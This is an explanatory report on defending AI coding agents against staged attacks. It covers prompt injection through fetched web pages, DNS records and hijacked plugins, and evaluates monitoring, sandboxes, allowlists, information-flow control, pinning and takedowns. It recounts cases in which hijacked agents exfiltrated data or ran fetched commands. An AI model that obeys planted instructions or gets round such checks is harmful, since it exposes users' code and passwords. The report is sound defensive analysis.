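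This resembles Recorded Future's advice about dead drops, except that the agent's fetch replaces the request to Telegram. But a genuine package may also download further components, start programs and contact new servers within seconds. The sequence is better evidence of an attack when the task gives no reason for it. In Rehberger's August 2026 test, for example, the user had only asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, which should not require running a downloaded program.

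### What disappears with fetched instructions

When an agent fetches instructions from a web page, there is no new program for a file scan to examine, and the network traffic looks like a visit to any other page. To find dead drops, MITRE recommends looking for programs that retrieve disguised server addresses from common web services. The instructions that ChatGPT fetched from GitHub in 2024 were not disguised, so a defender would need a scanner or classifier that analyses the content of such text to recognise it as hostile.

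Monitoring may still catch the agent's harmful actions. If the instructions make the agent read a password file and upload it to an unfamiliar server, the file access and the connection are as visible as they would be with malware. Harmful actions are harder to detect when they resemble the agent's legitimate output, as they did in Comment and Control.

A continuing channel might appear as repeated visits to one address. Rehberger's attack on OpenClaw used a routine that ran every thirty minutes, and analysts already look for such regular contact in malware traffic. However, Embrace The Red expects hijacked agents not to need frequent contact, which is plausible because an agent with a broad goal can work for a long time without new orders.

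Some fetches never appear on the company's network. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a secure system for testing coding agents, points out that AI providers offer web search and code execution on their own servers. This traffic does not pass through the customer's proxy, the gateway for outgoing connections. The test system therefore blocks such tools by default. A company that wants to keep them would need the provider's records to know what its agents had read.

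### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million fetches a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of the malicious fetches but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it would raise about ten true alarms and a thousand false ones, so about one alarm in a hundred would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 80 hours of work a day.

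A second, independent clue helps greatly. Suppose the company investigates an alarm only if a new program also makes an unusual connection, which happens after 90% of the malicious fetches and 1% of the harmless ones. About nine true alarms and ten false ones would remain, which is why Recorded Future's combination of evidence is useful. With coding agents, though, the clues may not be independent, because one ordinary package installation can produce an odd download, a new process and a new connection. An agent may also follow fetched instructions without starting a new program, so the second clue would be missing.

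### Stopping operations before they take effect

Software can also make the decision, so that a person doesn't have to review every alarm. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file, start another program or use the network, and blocks unsafe operations before they happen. Preset rules and stored decisions handle nearly all operations. A language model judges the rest, about 8 of the 28,000 in an average task, on whether they are safe and whether the task needs them.

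Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks, which combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent: text in the task description, a malicious tool, a script already on the machine, or a repository that triggered the attack during normal work. AgentBouncer reduced the success rate from 99.41% without a defence to 10.59%. In one data theft attempt, it usually let the malicious program read a configuration file, since reading it was harmless in itself, but always stopped the program from sending the contents to an unrelated server.

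The comparison with other defences shows that results depend heavily on what a defence monitors. Drift, which compares the agent's tool calls with a plan, stopped none of the attacks that came through malicious tools, planted scripts or poisoned repositories. The tool calls looked normal because the harm happened inside the programs they started. AgentSentinel, which monitors events on the machine, let 33.82% of all attacks succeed. It reacts only after an event, and in 24 attacks the full damage occurred even though it shut down the program responsible.

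AgentBouncer blocked at least one operation in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, a far higher false alarm rate than the 0.1% in the invented example. Most programs could continue without the blocked operation, so only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed. When there were no attacks, the agent completed about as many tasks with AgentBouncer as with no defence. The average task took 108 seconds instead of 60.

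The results are less informative about fetched instructions, because none of the 340 attacks fetched plain-language instructions from a remote page. AgentBouncer should still help when such instructions lead to a clearly harmful operation. But most of the attacks that got past it used steps that did not look dangerous on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Its judge also reads the agent's explanation of each tool call, and planted text can influence that explanation.

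### Sandboxes and permitted destinations

A sandbox limits what an agent and any program it starts can reach. It may restrict files, network connections and administrator rights. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents now come with such controls, citing the official documentation for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

The strictest common network control blocks all traffic except to a list of permitted destinations. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) explains that the list should use domain names rather than IP addresses, because the addresses of online services change. It suggests that sandboxes have no internet access by default, and that tasks needing access require approval and send their traffic through an inspecting proxy.

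A list of permitted destinations can block an attack without recognising it. In the 0DIN demonstration, such a list would probably have blocked the connection to the attacker's server even after the DNS record had delivered the command. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested data theft through prompt injection and reported that the agent sent data out in every run without a defence, and in two thirds of runs with extra warnings in the system prompt. With a list of permitted destinations, the agent tried to send data in every run and the list blocked every attempt. But the list had only four entries, three of them belonging to the agent's own company, and a coding agent usually needs many more.

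An ordinary proxy can check where a connection goes but not what it contains, so hostile content can still pass through a permitted service. More detailed rules reduce this risk. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy that inspects encrypted requests and can permit or deny them by website, by page and by whether the agent is reading or sending data. The proxy also has an audit mode, which records what a rule would block without blocking it. A company could use this mode to find out what its agents need before it enforces the rules.

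Davidovich and colleagues gave 12 AI models, each running in a coding agent, 89 tasks with and without a strict policy that combined a list of permitted destinations with limits on files and privileges. Under the policy, every model completed fewer tasks and cost more per task. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its costs rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

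The list of destinations may account for only a small part of the drop in success rates. Davidovich and colleagues also tested a milder policy that removed administrator rights but left the network open. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% under the milder policy and to 53.9% under the strict one. Grok 4.5's fell from 82.0% to 73.0% under the milder policy and was 74.9% under the strict one, although its costs kept rising. The study did not test the list alone. It also ran no attacks, so it cannot show how much the restrictions improved security.

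A fixed policy can also be too strict to use. When Joos and Pradel removed the language model from AgentBouncer and denied everything outside the preset rules, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. It could not save changes to the project's files, which most sandboxes normally allow.

### Tracking where data came from

Filtering by destination treats a request the same way whether the user or an untrusted web page prompted it. Information-flow control tries to distinguish these cases by tracking where data came from and restricting the actions it can trigger.

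*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system called FIDES. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. FIDES labels the emails as untrusted and stores their text outside the conversation, so the model that plans the task receives only a placeholder for them. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. FIDES stores the summary the same way, and the planning model sends it without reading it. A malicious email could spoil the summary but could not make the planning model choose a different recipient.

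Sometimes the planning model must read untrusted text to decide what to do. FIDES then marks the whole conversation as untrusted and refuses consequential actions, such as making a payment. It can make an exception for very limited information, such as the second model's yes-or-no answer to whether an email requests a meeting, because one such answer is unlikely to carry an attack.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, makes its plan before reading any untrusted data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that one model creates the plan from the user's request and a second model, which has no tools, processes outside data. Separate software records where each piece of data came from and applies security rules before every tool call.

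These designs are awkward for programming, because a coding agent often learns what to do next from an error message or a project file. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) propose a more flexible version in *Twin Agent*. An "Explore Agent" reads untrusted material but cannot act on it. It sends short hints to a "Safe Agent", which can act but does not see the material. In the coding test, each hint was limited to 100 characters, and a detector checked it for planted instructions.

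| System | Test | Tasks completed: without and with the defence | Successful attacks: without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in Hu and colleagues' test | Office, travel, banking and chat tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% and 30.9% | 41.5% and 0% |
| FIDES | The same kinds of task, with GPT-4o | 70–99% and 41–59%, depending on the kind of task | 152 attacks and none |
| Twin Agent | 232 coding tasks, with GPT-5.2 | 61.2% and 62.5% | 97.0% and 0% |

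All three stopped every attack in these tests, but CaMeL and FIDES made the agent much less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, which the table does not support. Hu and colleagues did limit CaMeL to three attempts at each plan instead of ten, but they put its original result at only about 35%. FIDES did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the loss of usefulness may be smaller with current ones.

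Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, because an attacker could have written the file. A coding agent does much the same when it follows a project's setup notes, so a strict version of FIDES would block a large part of the agent's normal work.

Twin Agent avoided this loss partly because the coding test treated only the bug report as untrusted, so the Safe Agent could read the repository and the output of its own commands directly. The result therefore does not cover planted text in a project's notes or a remote page that a command retrieves. Hu and colleagues also designed a stronger attack that took full control of the Explore Agent's hints and succeeded in 4.7% of tasks. The system costs about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

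Data is difficult to follow through a language model. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that traditional tracking software follows exact values as a program copies them, but a model may paraphrase a web page or let it influence a later decision without copying any of its words. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, is meant to reconstruct these influences afterwards, so it can help to explain an attack but cannot stop one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a narrower approach, Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced the details of a sensitive tool call.

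None of these systems controls a malicious program once the agent has started it. Their labels cover what the model reads and requests, but the program calls the operating system directly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore presents data-origin checks as an addition to sandboxes. A sandbox can limit what fetched code does, and origin checks can stop fetched instructions from triggering certain actions.

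### Recording prompts and tool calls

Ordinary logs can show that an agent uploaded a file but not why. In Elastic's case, the user's request might have settled whether the session was an intrusion, but the published evidence consists of processes, files and connections. Embrace The Red argues that companies need to monitor prompts, because without them it is extremely difficult to understand why an agent took a particular action. CrowdStrike's *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026), which announces a monitoring product, states that traditional security tools on the machine and the network cannot capture an agent's prompts or tool calls.

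A useful record includes the user's request, every tool call and the full text of everything the agent fetched. The web address alone may be worthless, because the attacker can change the page later. With the full text, an investigator could trace a harmful upload to a paragraph the agent read an hour earlier, and that paragraph may be the only direct evidence of the cause.

For fetched code, the same record covers only the start of the attack. In the 0DIN demonstration, it would have shown Claude Code running the project's documented setup, but not the command from the DNS record. Drift's failures in Joos and Pradel's tests point to the same gap. A defender therefore needs both the agent's records and Recorded Future's network, file and log evidence.

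Security companies have begun to add information about agents to their existing alerts. A rule from Elastic (2026) gives top priority to any alert in which a coding agent or similar AI tool ran the suspicious program or was that program itself. Sophos' data suggest that many such alerts will come from harmless activity. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* flags agents started with approval prompts switched off. Developers often do this to save time, so the flag is weak evidence of an attack, but it identifies sessions in which no person was checking each action.

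Embrace The Red also recommends monitoring agents' configuration files and skills for unexpected changes. This is equivalent to watching a computer's startup settings for malware, and it could reveal planted instructions before the agent follows them again. However, agents edit some of these files themselves. Elastic found that a general-purpose utility had written to Claude Code's memory file two days before the suspicious session on the Mac. This could have been tampering, but Elastic says the agent may have been updating its own notes.

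Complete records of an agent's work will contain private source code and sometimes passwords, so a company has to protect those records. It should also keep a copy on another system, because a hijacked agent with the user's permissions may be able to change or delete records on the computer where it runs.

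## Can the fetched material be checked before the agent acts on it?

Defenders who monitor network traffic and machine behaviour usually detect an attack only after it has begun. They would rather catch harmful content while it is still on a website or in a repository, before an agent reads or runs it. Researchers have done this at scale for one malware technique, the dead drop.

### Finding dead drops by their decoding method

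Attackers usually encode the server address in a dead drop, often in several steps, so a provider such as Pastebin cannot find it by searching for addresses. Trying every combination of encodings on every post would take too long. Providers have mostly removed dead drops one at a time, and an attacker can respond by posting a new address encoded the same way.

Malware must be able to decode its own dead drops. Fuller, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Web Application Security Through Proactive Dead Drop Resolver Remediation*, used this fact to build VADER, mainly at Georgia Tech. VADER runs a malware sample under controlled conditions, marks any data that the sample downloads from a popular web service, and follows that data through the program. If the data becomes the address of a new connection, the sample uses a dead drop. VADER then compares the steps between download and connection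 with known decoding methods and lists the matching methods in order, which the researchers call a recipe. VADER can recover the recipe even after the dead drop has gone offline, because it can substitute placeholder data for the missing text.

A defender can use the recipe from one sample to find dead drops that the sample never contacted. The defender applies the recipe to other public posts, looks for an address in the result and checks that address against lists of known malicious servers. For example, the malware Mudrop took its server's address from a WordPress blog. Its recipe led to three more WordPress blogs with different encoded text, one pointing to the same server and two to new ones.

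Fuller and colleagues tested 100,000 Windows samples uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware scanning service, between 2012 and 2022. VADER identified 8,906 samples that used dead drops, and seven recipes covered them all. The researchers then applied the recipes to a public collection of recorded network traffic and found 72 more dead drops on 11 platforms, which led to 67 server addresses. The number of platforms rose 57.1%, from seven to 11, but the paper's abstract gives that figure as the increase in dead drops.

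VADER confirmed the 67 addresses by finding them on existing lists of malicious servers. It discovered the dead drops, not the addresses, although Georgia Tech's *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a summary for general readers, calls the addresses new. The method depends on someone else identifying the server first. In eight cases, the attacker posted the dead drop before its server appeared on a list, so VADER could not have confirmed it that day.

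Only four of the 72 were false alarms, all from single-step recipes, probably because honest users also encode web addresses in simple ways. But the researchers counted a false alarm only when a provider left the content online after they reported it, and a cautious provider might have removed some harmless content too. VADER may also do less well against newer malware. None of the samples strongly encrypted its dead drop or used the most advanced tools for hiding how a program works.

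### What replaces the decoding method in plain language?

VADER works because the decoder is inside programs that have already infected their victims, and the attacker cannot change the decoder without updating every copy. The decoded text is also recognisable because it contains an address that a defender can look up.

The AI model reads fetched instructions the same way it reads legitimate documentation, so the attacker needs no custom decoder that an analyst could recover. This makes the text easier for a person to read, but a scanner has no fixed pattern to search for when an attacker can keep rewording the instructions. Legitimate documentation is also full of requests to install packages, change settings and contact servers, so containing instructions does not by itself make a page suspicious.

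Some details are harder to reword. An instruction to install a package must include the package's name, and an instruction to send data somewhere must include the destination. The package's name exposed the attack from the Downloads folder. A defender who finds one planted file can also search for others that mention the same package, account or address. This search resembles the last step of VADER's method, which is to look up a decoded address. It is less powerful than a recipe, because an attacker can register a new name far more easily than replace the decoder on thousands of infected computers.

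Prompt injections may use the same persuasion strategies even when their wording differs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, identified attack strategies that worked across 21 of 41 tested behaviours and on several families of models. The organisers give each AI company the attacks on its own models and share the full dataset with government AI institutes in the UK and the US. A detector trained on these attacks might recognise the same strategy in unfamiliar wording. Its output would be an estimate, though, whereas a decoding recipe either produces a known malicious address or does not.

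A defender could also give a suspicious page to an agent in an isolated environment and watch what happens, much as VADER runs malware. The test would show only what one model did on one occasion. Another model might respond differently, or the page might affect only agents working on a certain kind of task. Running an agent takes much more computation than decoding a line of text, so the test would suit a few suspicious pages better than a search of all of GitHub.

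### The gap between review and use

A check applies only to the version checked, and an attacker can change the material before the agent uses it. Programmers call this weakness "time of check to time of use." The gap between check and use may last a fraction of a second in conventional software, but it can last for months with a staged payload.

In the 0DIN demonstration, a reviewer could have approved every file in the repository without seeing the harmful command, which was in a DNS record. Hall and Engelbrecht note that nobody examines the parts of such an attack together. A code scanner would find a DNS lookup, a network monitor would record an ordinary query, and the agent would be following a documented setup step.

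Add-ons for coding agents can have the same gap without any hidden server. Red Hat (2026) describes a way of distributing Claude Code plugins without pinning them or checking their contents. A user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever the repository's default branch contains at that moment, so a single malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. The user has also agreed only to the installation, but an installed skill may call a command that starts a script, which then contacts an outside service.

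An attacker can also hijack an add-on that someone else wrote. An earlier study by AIR describes the hijacking of 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, through takeovers of their repositories. Anyone who had reviewed one of those skills before the takeover would have had no reason to distrust it.

One remedy is to repeat the review for every release. The Hacker News' *WordPress Adds Automated Plugin Reviews to Block High-Risk Updates Before Distribution* (2026) reports that WordPress, the website software, will automatically review plugin releases and hold back high-risk ones. It introduced the change after someone caught a backdoor in a plugin before it reached users. WordPress can do this because it distributes the updates itself. It does not control a page that a plugin fetches from another site after installation, and the open web has no distributor who could review each change.

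### Pinning and Plugin4Shell

For code, the usual safeguard against changes after review is pinning. A project or marketplace records the identifier of the reviewed version, and the software is supposed to install only that version. In Git, the system GitHub uses to track changes, the identifier is a 40-character string that stands for one exact snapshot of the code.

A version label such as "v2" is much weaker, because anyone who controls the repository can move it to different code. Palo Alto Networks' *Unpinned GitHub actions* warns of this danger for reusable components in GitHub Actions. It cites GitHub's advice to use the full identifier, the only way to ensure that a component stays the same. Robert, a technical blogger, describes a real attack on two such components. For one, the attackers moved 15 labels to malicious code in 39 seconds. Only projects that had pinned a full, legitimate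 identifier escaped.

Pinning works only if the software enforces it. The four coding agents with the Plugin4Shell flaw, which AIR published on 17 September 2026, did not enforce it. A company could review a plugin, pin that version and still get different code, even though the installation appeared to have respected the pin.

Marketplaces could not fully fix the flaw, because the agent controls what it installs. According to AIR, a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins almost only from GitHub. That would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not protect Gemini CLI. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and says the flaw did not affect it.

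The fix is simple. After downloading a plugin, the agent compares the code with the pin and stops if they differ. Four days after AIR published its report, Anthropic had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A correctly pinned plugin therefore gives little assurance to people who still use Gemini CLI.

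Even a correctly enforced pin covers only the files in the pinned version, so it would not have stopped the 0DIN attack. An honest developer can extend the protection by recording a fingerprint of each file that a script downloads, so that the script rejects any file that doesn't match. An attacker who writes the script will not do this, so the agent or its sandbox would have to require it.

Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews and pins the newer version. It is even less practical for web pages. An agent could store a fingerprint of a page its user approved, but documentation changes for good reasons, and many sites show slightly different content on each visit, so the agent would reject many harmless pages.

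### How well models resist injected text

If nobody can approve a page in advance, the agent has to handle any malicious instructions it finds there. AI companies train their models to ignore planted instructions, and some add classifiers that examine content or proposed actions. Anthropic publishes test results in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) reported those for Fable 5, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 5. The table compares them with results from the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*.

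| Model and date | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic's coding test, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic's test of an agent that uses a graphical interface | 17.8% after one attempt; 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| 13 models, March 2026 | Competition with 464 people, 41 scenarios and 272,000 attempts | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
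| Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic's coding test, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. In the graphical-interface test, fewer than one in five attacks succeeded at first, but most had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Real attackers can often try repeatedly, by changing a page or by placing the same text where many agents will read it. The risk implied by a reported percentage therefore depends on what it counts. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model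 is far safer.

Results also depend on the kind of task. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but its successor, Opus 4.8, had an attack success rate of 2.09% in the comparison with Fable 5. The newer model may have been weaker, or Anthropic may have made the attacks stronger. Because the attack sets can change between system cards, these figures are more useful for comparing models within a single test than for tracking progress over time.

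In Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 (the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards), and 2.0% against Opus 5. The success rate more than halved between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the differences among the last three models are small.

A 0% result does not show that a model is immune. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The sample is not random because the testers chose the scenarios, and a determined attacker will look for attacks they missed. Anthropic has also released newer models since July. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November system card, which again has a section on prompt injection.

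In the competition, contestants made almost 600 attempts each on average, so they could learn from many failures. About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, including some against every model. As with the competitions that Damianakis and Psounis examined, this figure includes early experiments, so a finished attack would probably do better than the average. However, AI companies have since replaced the two models at the ends of the range.

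Rehberger's attack succeeded up to 80% of the time against Claude Code with Opus 5, a month after Anthropic published its results. A single attack can succeed far more often than a benchmark average suggests, because the benchmark covers many attacks, most of which fail, whereas Rehberger searched for one that worked and then repeated it. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that in a few cases the agent noticed the harmful code and tried to stop it, but was blocked by the classifier that was supposed to protect the user.

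The safeguards in the Opus 4.6 test also reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. They may slow an attacker with few attempts, but a company should not rely on them where one success would expose important passwords.

All these figures are more informative about fetched instructions than about fetched code, because a model can recognise hostile text only if it reads it. In the 0DIN demonstration, Claude Code never read the fetched command.

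### Showing users what a command will fetch

Hall and Engelbrecht propose that the agent show its user what a setup command will do, including the contents of any script the command starts and anything that script fetches while running. They also advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends.

This could have helped in their own demonstration. The user would have seen that an apparently routine step downloaded text from a DNS record and ran it as a command. The text was encoded, so few people could have told what it did. But a project has little reason to run encoded text from a DNS record during setup, so an alert user might have stopped there.

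The proposal is hard to carry out because an agent that reads a script in advance cannot always predict what the script will fetch. The address may depend on an earlier result, or the first download may fetch a second one. Software that intercepts operations, as AgentBouncer does, could pause the script at each download and show the user the content. It would then have to run the exact copy the user approved, because the attacker's server could return something different on a second fetch.

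Approval also doesn't protect the user if an attack can bypass it. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found a flaw that bypassed approval in six widely used products.

The greatest difficulty is the amount of material to check. If setting up a project involves 200 downloads, a user who spends 30 seconds on each would need an hour and 40 minutes, and 30 seconds is not enough to understand an unfamiliar program. Most people would soon approve everything without reading it, or switch the approval prompts off, as many developers already do.

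A more limited display would be easier to use. The agent's software could stay silent about pinned components and warn only when a step is about to run content that comes from outside the project and could change at any time. Ordinary software could detect many of these cases without judging whether the content is hostile, so persuasive wording in the content would not affect the check. Some legitimate installers also run such content and would trigger the warning. A company could reduce these warnings by having its security staff review and pin common tools for all its developers, but an individual would have to assess each tool alone.

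Even the modest version would do little against fetched instructions. An agent researching a programming problem may open dozens of web pages, none of them pinned, and may treat any of them as guidance. Warnings about every page would not help the user, who would have to read everything the agent reads to judge the pages properly.

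## Can removing the remote content stop the attack?

If nobody catches the harmful content in advance, defenders can still ask its host to delete it. Once the later part of a staged attack is gone, the first part should do little harm to new victims. In malware cases, hosts have often been slow to cooperate, and some attackers have recovered within hours. Agents add another difficulty because an attack can leave planted text in places that no web host controls.

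### The Marsea study

Researchers at Georgia Tech studied these takedowns and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in August 2023. With the security company Netskope, they built Marsea, a tool that works out how a malware sample uses a web service and which account and content the sample relies on. They wanted to give providers proof of abuse that they could act on quickly.

Malware often contacts a popular site only to check that the computer is online, so a visit to Pastebin does not prove abuse. Marsea therefore tracks what the malware does with the data it receives. Like VADER, it runs the program under controlled conditions, with placeholder data instead of the real content, which may have disappeared years ago. When the program tests that data, for example by looking for a certain word, Marsea follows both possible results. It then checks how data flows through the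 program against six rules.

| What the malware does | Type of abuse |
|---|---|
| Receives data, saves it as a file and runs the file | Execute |
| Receives data and saves it as a file without running it | File download |
| Receives data and uses it in memory, for example as a command | Message fetch |
| Receives an address and connects to it | Jump server, another name for a dead drop |
| Reads a file on the computer and sends it out | File upload |
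| Collects other information, such as the username, and sends it out | Message push |

If the data follows none of these paths, Marsea reports no abuse. About a third of the samples that Netskope had suspected were only checking the connection. The researchers analysed 20 samples by hand and found 43 uses of a web service, of which Marsea correctly identified 40.

Their main example is a malware sample called Zusy. Marsea found that it read a post on Pastebin and saved the text as a settings file for a cryptocurrency miner. Zusy contained only the post's identifier, so Marsea reconstructed the request and used it to look up the post and the account behind it. The post was 21 days old when someone first uploaded Zusy to VirusTotal, and it was still online when the research began. Pastebin removed it and acted against the account after the researchers sent their evidence. Zusy had no control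 server of its own, so the removal cut off its only remote source.

### How common the abuse was, and how long it lasted

To measure growth, the researchers took 3,000 random Windows samples from VirusTotal, 1,000 for each year from 2020 to 2022. The number that communicated only through popular web services rose from 53 to 141 and then to 173, an increase of 226%. Recorded Future suspected this kind of trend but could not demonstrate it. However, the researchers counted samples, not families, so a few families with many versions could account for much of the rise.

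The researchers then added 7,000 samples that Netskope suspected of abusing web services. Among all 10,000 samples, Marsea identified 893 that abused them. These came from 97 malware families and used 29 services. Google Drive was the most popular, and 263 samples used it to fetch and run a program.

The attackers' content was still online for 430 of the 893 samples. It consisted of 129 items, such as files, posts and profile pages. On average, an item was created 253 days before the malware that used it was first uploaded to VirusTotal. The delay varied greatly between services. For example, it averaged 59 days on Google Drive, 583 on GitHub and 813 on Dropbox. These averages cover only content that was still online, not anything a provider had already removed.

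Those 253 days passed before anyone had found and reported the malware, so even a provider that answers every report within an hour could not have shortened them. Providers can only reduce this delay by searching for harmful content themselves, which VADER is meant to help them do.

### How quickly providers acted

The researchers reported all 129 items, and providers had removed about half of them (65) by the time the study appeared. The removal rate depended heavily on the provider.

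| Provider | Items reported | Items removed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastebin | 13 | 13 | 1 day |
| Discord | 21 | 17 | 2 days |
| Dropbox | 10 | 10 | 11 days |
| GitHub | 27 | 1 | 103 days |
| Google | 42 | 11 | 138 days |

Providers other than GitHub and Google removed 53 of 60 items within two weeks. GitHub's poor result is hard to reconcile with Recorded Future's description of GitHub's teams as very responsive. The two may reflect different kinds of report, but the poor result matters more for coding agents, which use GitHub constantly.

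In September 2023, Georgia Tech's *Playing Hide and Seek with a New Breed of Malware* reported a higher removal rate, 79.8%. If that is a share of the same 129 items, providers had removed about 103 by then, and at least 31 of the extra removals must have come from GitHub or Google. Both companies had therefore been slow in many cases where they eventually acted. Reports based on VADER eventually led to an even higher removal rate. Providers had removed 43 of its 72 newly found dead drops by June 2025, according to Georgia Tech (2025), and 94.4% by the time Fuller and colleagues published their paper.

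The reporting process may explain some of the delay. Google gave the researchers no way to submit their proof of abuse, so whoever reviewed the report had to judge the file without it. GitHub and Discord replied to the researchers and kept them informed. Pastebin also accepted reports without further discussion but removed everything in about a day, so a simple process does not have to be slow.

### Following the attacker to other accounts

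One confirmed item can lead investigators to many more. The researchers found a Pastebin post used by a malware family called Ursu. The same account had published 46 other posts, one of which led to a second account with 30 more. Pastebin removed all 76 additional posts. If the researchers had reported only the original post, the attacker would have kept two working accounts.

Attackers also switch accounts. The study found four malware families that had done so, two of them by moving to a different service. All four changed their account names. The two that switched services kept the same filename, so the new provider could have recognised the file, rather than investigating from scratch, if the previous host had shared its details.

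It also helps if a provider removes the earliest content, because new victims then never reach the later stages. In the infection chains the researchers reconstructed, the first programs contacted only popular web services, and later ones relied increasingly on the attackers' own servers. An attacker who loses a server near the end of the chain can put a new payload at the beginning.

Some content should stay online even though malware uses it. Several malware samples downloaded legitimate open-source software from GitHub, including a cryptocurrency miner, and ran it on victims' computers. Deleting those projects would have harmed their ordinary users, so the researchers excluded them from the removal figures.

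### Refusals and stalled reports

A provider may understand the evidence and still refuse to remove the content. Emerging Threats' *Vidar Stealer Picks Up Steam!* is the original account of Steam's refusal to remove profiles that the Vidar infostealer used as dead drops. It listed six profiles, each showing a control server's address in plain text. All six were still online on 18 January 2023, after the researchers had reported them. ThreatFox (2026), a public database of malware addresses, listed another Steam profile as a Vidar control address in January 2026, almost three years after the refusal.

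Steam does remove other malicious content. TechNadu reports that Steam had taken down a set of malicious wallpapers by the time researchers published their report on them in 2026, and that Valve removed an infected game in February 2025. Steam's policy on profiles may have changed since 2023. Its concern for users' freedom to share information also applies more naturally to a line of text than to an infected game.

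In another case, the company responsible doubted the evidence. Infoblox, which tracks attackers through DNS traffic, investigated a group or person it calls Detour Dog, who had infected tens of thousands of websites. The infected sites queried the attacker's DNS server for commands, which came back as text in DNS records, much like the payload in the 0DIN demonstration. Most of the commands were to do nothing, but occasionally one instructed a site to redirect a visitor to a scam, or to fetch malware and pass it on.

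On 24 June 2025, Infoblox reported the server's domain to WebNIC, the registrar the attacker had used. The two companies exchanged 16 emails over four weeks. WebNIC acknowledged the abuse but then accepted its customer's denial. It also answered with the wrong type of DNS record, one that gives a website's numerical address and would not contain the orders. Infoblox showed how to trigger a malicious response, but on 22 July WebNIC replied that the domain seemed to be inactive.

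ICANN, the organisation that accredits registrars, sent WebNIC a breach notice on 29 July. The next day, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, took over the domain so that infected sites would contact its server instead of the attacker's. Detour Dog set up a replacement domain within hours, again through WebNIC, and regained control of the sites. Shadowserver took over the second domain on 6 August. In about 48 hours it received more than 39 million queries from roughly 30,000 infected sites.

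The first takeover therefore delayed the attacker by a few hours, after defenders had worked for more than a month. The second at least produced a list of websites that needed cleaning, which deleting the domain would not have done. The case also shows that a server that is harmless most of the time helps an attacker, because a brief inspection is likely to find nothing wrong.

### Content that nobody can delete

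Some attackers store their payloads on public blockchains, where no host can remove them. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025), a report for Google, describes a North Korean group that has done this since February 2025. The group poses as recruiters and gives software developers a coding test that involves downloading files from sites such as GitHub. The files contain a small program that fetches the next stage from a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain.

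The owner of the contract can still change what it delivers. The North Korean group updated one contract more than 20 times in its first four months, at an average cost of $1.37 per update. Reading the contract costs nothing and leaves no transaction on the public record. Researchers can have websites that display blockchain records label the contract as malicious, but the label does not stop malware from using it.

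*New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that uses the same technique to spread infostealers through hacked WordPress sites. Google has tracked that group since late 2023, so the North Korean group adopted a method that criminals had already tested.

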